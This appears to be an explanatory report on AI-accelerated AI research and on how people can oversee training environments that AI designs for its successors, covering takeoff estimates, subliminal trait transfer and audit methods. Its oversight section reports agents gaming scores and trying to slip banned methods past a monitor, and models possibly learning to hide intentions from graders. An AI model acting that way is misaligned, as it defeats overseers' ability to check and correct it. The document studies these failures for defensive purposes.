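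He also told Transformer that the need for data will slow the automation of AI research itself. Much of that work depends on knowledge that people have never written down, such as how to choose a promising experiment or run a computing cluster "the size of small cities". Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their job, he suspects a company would need months of recordings to begin. The first attempt to train on them would fail, and people would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He expects many such delays to lengthen the takeoff by several years.

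Reed warns that his essay makes "bombastic claims" and calls part of the argument about data a guess. The experiments with recreated websites count against his strongest claim, but not against his doubts about work that leaves few records.

AI research may be his weakest example, because an AI company can watch its systems fail at its own research and build tasks around the failures. This reply applies to experiments and code but not to running a chip factory. However, a software explosion wouldn't need new chips.

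Forethought argues that, for the rest of the economy, only the method of learning has to carry over from simulated to real work. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method to master chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess can't play Go. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their work for four months, which would give AI more than 300 years of experience per job. Reed doubts that an isolated system could even identify the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to test methods on.

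If Reed is right about failed attempts, the number of rounds matters more than the hours of recording. If each round of recording and retraining takes four months, three rounds would take a year and nine would take three. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion, which leaves time for about three rounds.

### How strong was the loop in 2026?

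Cunningham and colleagues use published data for a rough estimate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so they assume that a given percentage increase in effort eventually brings the same percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimate that an increase of 1% in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about

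1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If those 16 points account for the whole increase, each point raised productivity by about 9% (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the true gain per point even further below the threshold. They also think the gain per point is increasing.

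Two of the economists say in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper itself lists a shortage of data among the possible obstacles, but suggests that developers may be able to automate data production for the later stages of training, including the design of environments.

Anthropic's reports from the same period are consistent with an estimate below the threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reported that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

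Newer evidence suggests that Anthropic was close to that point. On November 5, after an 11-week investigation with access to internal data and staff, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports the main findings in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It said people remained in control of the research.

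These findings don't flatly contradict Anthropic's statement. Based on METR's central estimate, if AI caused more than half of the extra speed, AI alone made progress between 1.45 and 1.9 times as fast. METR also counted recent models that Anthropic had not released, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* in the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

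The result counts against Greenblatt's expectation of steady progress, since he had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the same newsletter. But the result doesn't show that he was wrong about environments. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could help others go faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the speedup comes from better environments.

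A doubling of speed could also be either a one-time gain or part of a self-sustaining acceleration. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point, productivity doubles in about five points (1.15⁵ ≈ 2), so the gain would exceed the threshold if the staff were right and the newer model was less than five points ahead of Mythos 5. But the figures come from informal polls and interviews, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to run. Companies are also putting more resources into AI research, and an acceleration that depends on such increases is not yet self-sustaining. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research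 compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

### What would settle the disagreements

Greenblatt thinks better environments only maintain the current trend in AI progress, while others expect them to cause a jump above it. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model with equal computing power, one in environments built by last year's best AI and the other in environments built by this year's. If the developer repeated the test each year, a steadily growing advantage for the newer environments would count against Greenblatt's view, and a constant or shrinking one would support it.

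Forethought's equal handicap is easiest to test where models already outperform the best people, such as in parts of mathematics. A developer could record how much time and computing power it takes to create practice tasks that produce each further improvement of the same size. If the amounts needed kept rising faster than better models could reduce them, Forethought would have to give up its claim that the acceleration continues. If they rose once and then leveled off, the main version of its argument would look right.

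Reed and Forethought make different predictions about an agent trained only on simulated work. To test them, researchers could give the agent jobs that leave few written records, such as settling disputed insurance claims, with no more examples than a new employee gets. Success in several such jobs would undermine Reed's claim that AI has to learn from wide deployment. If companies had to repeatedly record work and retrain the agent for each job, Forethought's estimate of a year would be too short.

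To find out whether the loop as a whole sustains itself, a company would need to hold its staff and computing power roughly constant and see whether progress still sped up. Companies are unlikely to do that voluntarily for long, but detailed records of a company's inputs would allow a reasonable estimate. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its own pace. If the report separated the effects of AI, staff and computing power, it would narrow the range of plausible answers more than another benchmark score would.

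## How can people oversee training that AI designs for its successors?

A model that designs training for its successor makes decisions that people may never see. Suppose a developer asks the model for 10,000 accounting tasks. The graders might reward an agent for closing the month's books quickly but never check whether it invented a missing receipt. If no client in any of the tasks asks for something improper, the agent gets no practice at refusing. Such gaps can arise without anyone intending them. LegoEnv had one because none of its tasks rewarded an agent for doing nothing.

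People can keep some of these decisions for themselves. When Chen, Li and colleagues let a model choose the settings for its own puzzles, they fixed the reward and the puzzles used to measure its progress, and they used a program to make each proposal obey their constraints. A model that writes whole environments, as in SPADE, can go wrong in far more ways.

### Mistakes, inherited traits and intent

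The designer might make an honest mistake, pass on one of its own traits without trying to, or deliberately influence its successor.

There is plenty of evidence of mistakes, but many of them, like LegoEnv's unsolvable tasks, mostly waste effort. A grader that rewards cheating is more worrying, because the model may learn to misbehave on other tasks too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Betley and colleagues in which training on a narrow task made language models misbehave broadly. Anthropic suspects that environments have broad effects on its own models too. After cybersecurity incidents involving those models, it found no single root cause, but it did find that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models, and it thinks updated training environments are the reason.

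Evidence of deliberate influence is much thinner. The nearest example is in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows program by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invented ways to train faults such as deception out of other models. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, a monitor flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same training to try to get a luckier score. In ten, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it disguised a banned plan. Some cases involved more than one of these. So agents did try to mislead their overseers about training material, but they did it to get a higher score, not to pass on goals of their own. The 2.4% is also a poor guide to a model that was trying hard to avoid detection, which these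 apparently weren't.

People can also sabotage training data. One contractor admitted sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which draws on reporting by 404 Media.

### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Inherited traits are the hardest of these to spot. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and Nief and colleagues have since repeated the experiment:

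1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, to imitate 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal, with 50 different questions and 100 answers to each.

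The student often names cats, although its training data contained neither the word nor the teacher's instructions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats this as one of several kinds of "covert influence", in which human readers and model judges find at most a slight trace of the trait in the data.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies the effect in models that also process images, gives a geometric explanation. Teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. The teacher's trait moves it a distance ε in some direction d, where d has length 1. Training on the teacher's numbers then moves the student by a small step, s. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

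‖s‖² − 2ε(s · d)

If the step points slightly in the teacher's direction, s · d is positive, and a small enough step brings the student closer. For example, with ε = 1, a step of length 0.1 and s · d = 0.02, the squared distance falls by 0.03. The student can therefore pick up a love of cats while training only to continue lists of numbers. The argument depends on a shared starting point, so it gives no reason to expect the same transfer between unrelated models.

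Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million numbers, while a LoRA correction of rank 8 has 64,000. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, faded at higher ones, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They found no transfer for dolphins in Qwen, and none at all in Llama 3.1.

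It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The table shows the results after it learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 50.4% |
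| Qwen's default | None | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT's | ChatGPT's | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT's | None | 13.0% |
| ChatGPT's | Qwen's default | 0.9% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable channel for passing on behavior. That makes accidental inheritance less of a worry, but a safety test that uses one system prompt could miss a trait that shows up in nearly every answer under another. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's training service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the LoRA explanation covers those models.

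The students in these experiments imitate text that a teacher wrote. Many environment pipelines similarly train a model on a stronger model's successful attempts, so they are the most exposed to traits being passed on this way. In reinforcement learning, the successor learns from its own attempts, and the designer influences it only through the tasks and the scores. Whether a trait can be passed on through these alone is still an open question.

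### What a sample of 300 can find

The simplest check is for people to read some of the environments. If a share f of a large collection is faulty, a random sample of n environments includes at least one faulty one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the training environments are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one that is faulty. If only one in 10,000 is faulty, a sample of the same size will usually include none.

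| Share faulty | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 | Sample of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If a reviewer finds no faults in a sample of 300, a collection of 100,000 environments could still contain about 1,000 faulty ones. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes every fault. A reviewer who recognizes only half of them has a 78% chance of finding one in the first case, rather than 95%, and would need a sample of about 600 to reach 95%.

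A developer that spends $1 billion on environments can afford to audit a large sample of them. At an hour per environment and $100 an hour, checking 30,000 would cost $3 million. Auditors can also do better than sampling at random, because faults often come in batches, as they did in LegoEnv. Checking a few environments from each template, and from each model that wrote them, would catch a fault that affects one whole template but is rare in the full collection.

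None of this would help with a trait hidden in lists of numbers. An auditor could read all 10,000 lists and approve every one.

### Checks that don't depend on reading the tasks

A developer can combine sampling with other checks, which fail in different ways.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People approve the specification | Wrong goals and missing skills | Code that doesn't match the specification |
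| Random audits | Common faults that a reader would recognize | Rare faults and hidden traits |
| Records of which model made what | Other work by a designer already known to be faulty | Faults that nobody has noticed |
| Tests that people build and keep separate | Bad behavior in the trained model, whatever its cause | Behavior that nobody thought to test |
| Review by a different model family | Mistakes peculiar to one family | Mistakes that most models share |
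| Small trial runs | Harm that appears early | Harm that takes long training or a more capable model |

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used several of these together. Before training anything, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the results. One monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts. Another rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper's description. Any edit to approved code required another review. This closes much of the gap between a specification and what the code does.

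The researchers also held back a test for each fault. They left these tests out of the agents' instructions, and the operating system blocked access to the test data. Because the researchers used the hidden tests to choose among the leading methods, they needed a separate test for the winner. For this they used Petri, a tool in which one model plays out scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior and a judge scores the responses. But the agents, monitors, scenario player and judge were all Claude models, so a blind spot common to that family could have affected every stage.

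Separate tests can't cover failures that nobody has imagined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because it failed in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. Anthropic says its pre-release audits didn't predict the severity of the misbehavior behind its cybersecurity incidents. Both companies then wrote new tests based on these failures.

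Records are most useful after something has gone wrong. OpenAI accidentally let graders see the written reasoning of some models during reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader and hides its intentions. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' reasoning remained about as useful for monitoring. But Redwood Research points out that any misbehavior OpenAI missed as a result could spread to later models trained partly on these models' outputs. With good records, a developer could at least list those later models.

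Good records are hard to keep, even for material that people supposedly wrote. OpenAI's contractors lose their jobs if they use AI to do their work, but some use it anyway. International Business Times reports that reviewers are instructed to look for signs such as repetitive phrasing instead of using AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. A task labelled as human-made may therefore have been written by an unknown model.

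### Could AI-designed training make models safer?

People have time to write tests and training data for only so many kinds of misbehavior. AI could cover more of them, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner provide the strongest evidence for this. Their agents worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training a small open model for about half an hour at a time. The researchers measured success on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

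share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one score does not improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

The top method for each of the ten faults also improved results on the hidden test. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's summary. The comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer could afford many more attempts by agents.

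In a smaller experiment, a model designed training data for a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and could create training data but not change the training method. It made more than 50 attempts, and the best used only about 2,400 examples and produced a model that scored 65% on Petri. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

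The side effects show why people still need to look at the details. The agents had to preserve the small models' general abilities, and every winning method passed the check for this. Yet the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check used such small samples that it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

Other studies support the optimistic view in less detail. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces flattery, political bias and some kinds of jailbreak with minimal human help. Good behavior can also spread from one field to another, as bad behavior does. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that researchers added a small share of conversations rewarding traits such as honesty and humility to a model's reinforcement learning. Scores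 improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone improved results on deception and reward hacking. If a few well-chosen environments can help this widely, an AI that designs training wouldn't have to anticipate every failure.

The main weakness of this argument is that the agents need something to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that new or rare faults have no benchmark, and that some may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. They therefore expect that safety could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

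### What developers have committed to

OpenAI has made the most specific public commitments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", conceding that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

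The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for AI agents to clean up training datasets, alongside manual review, and for graders that penalize attempts to exploit the environment. Under the guidelines, graders should also not see a model's reasoning, the rule that OpenAI had accidentally broken, and developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. The article doesn't mention an equivalent record of which model built each environment. Using agents to clean the data also means that AI does part of the checking.

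OpenAI has also used small trial runs. In August, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested behavior and safeguards at a smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November, it had introduced the safety cases it had earlier proposed, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says there that it also requires stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training and holds a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It admits that these measures slow down releases.

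OpenAI says developers shouldn't try to have AI systems improve themselves with no people involved "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. That position doesn't rule out having AI design most of a curriculum while a person approves it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has started work on shared technical practices because risks now emerge during development, before a model's release. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements, though its work could later inform formal standards.
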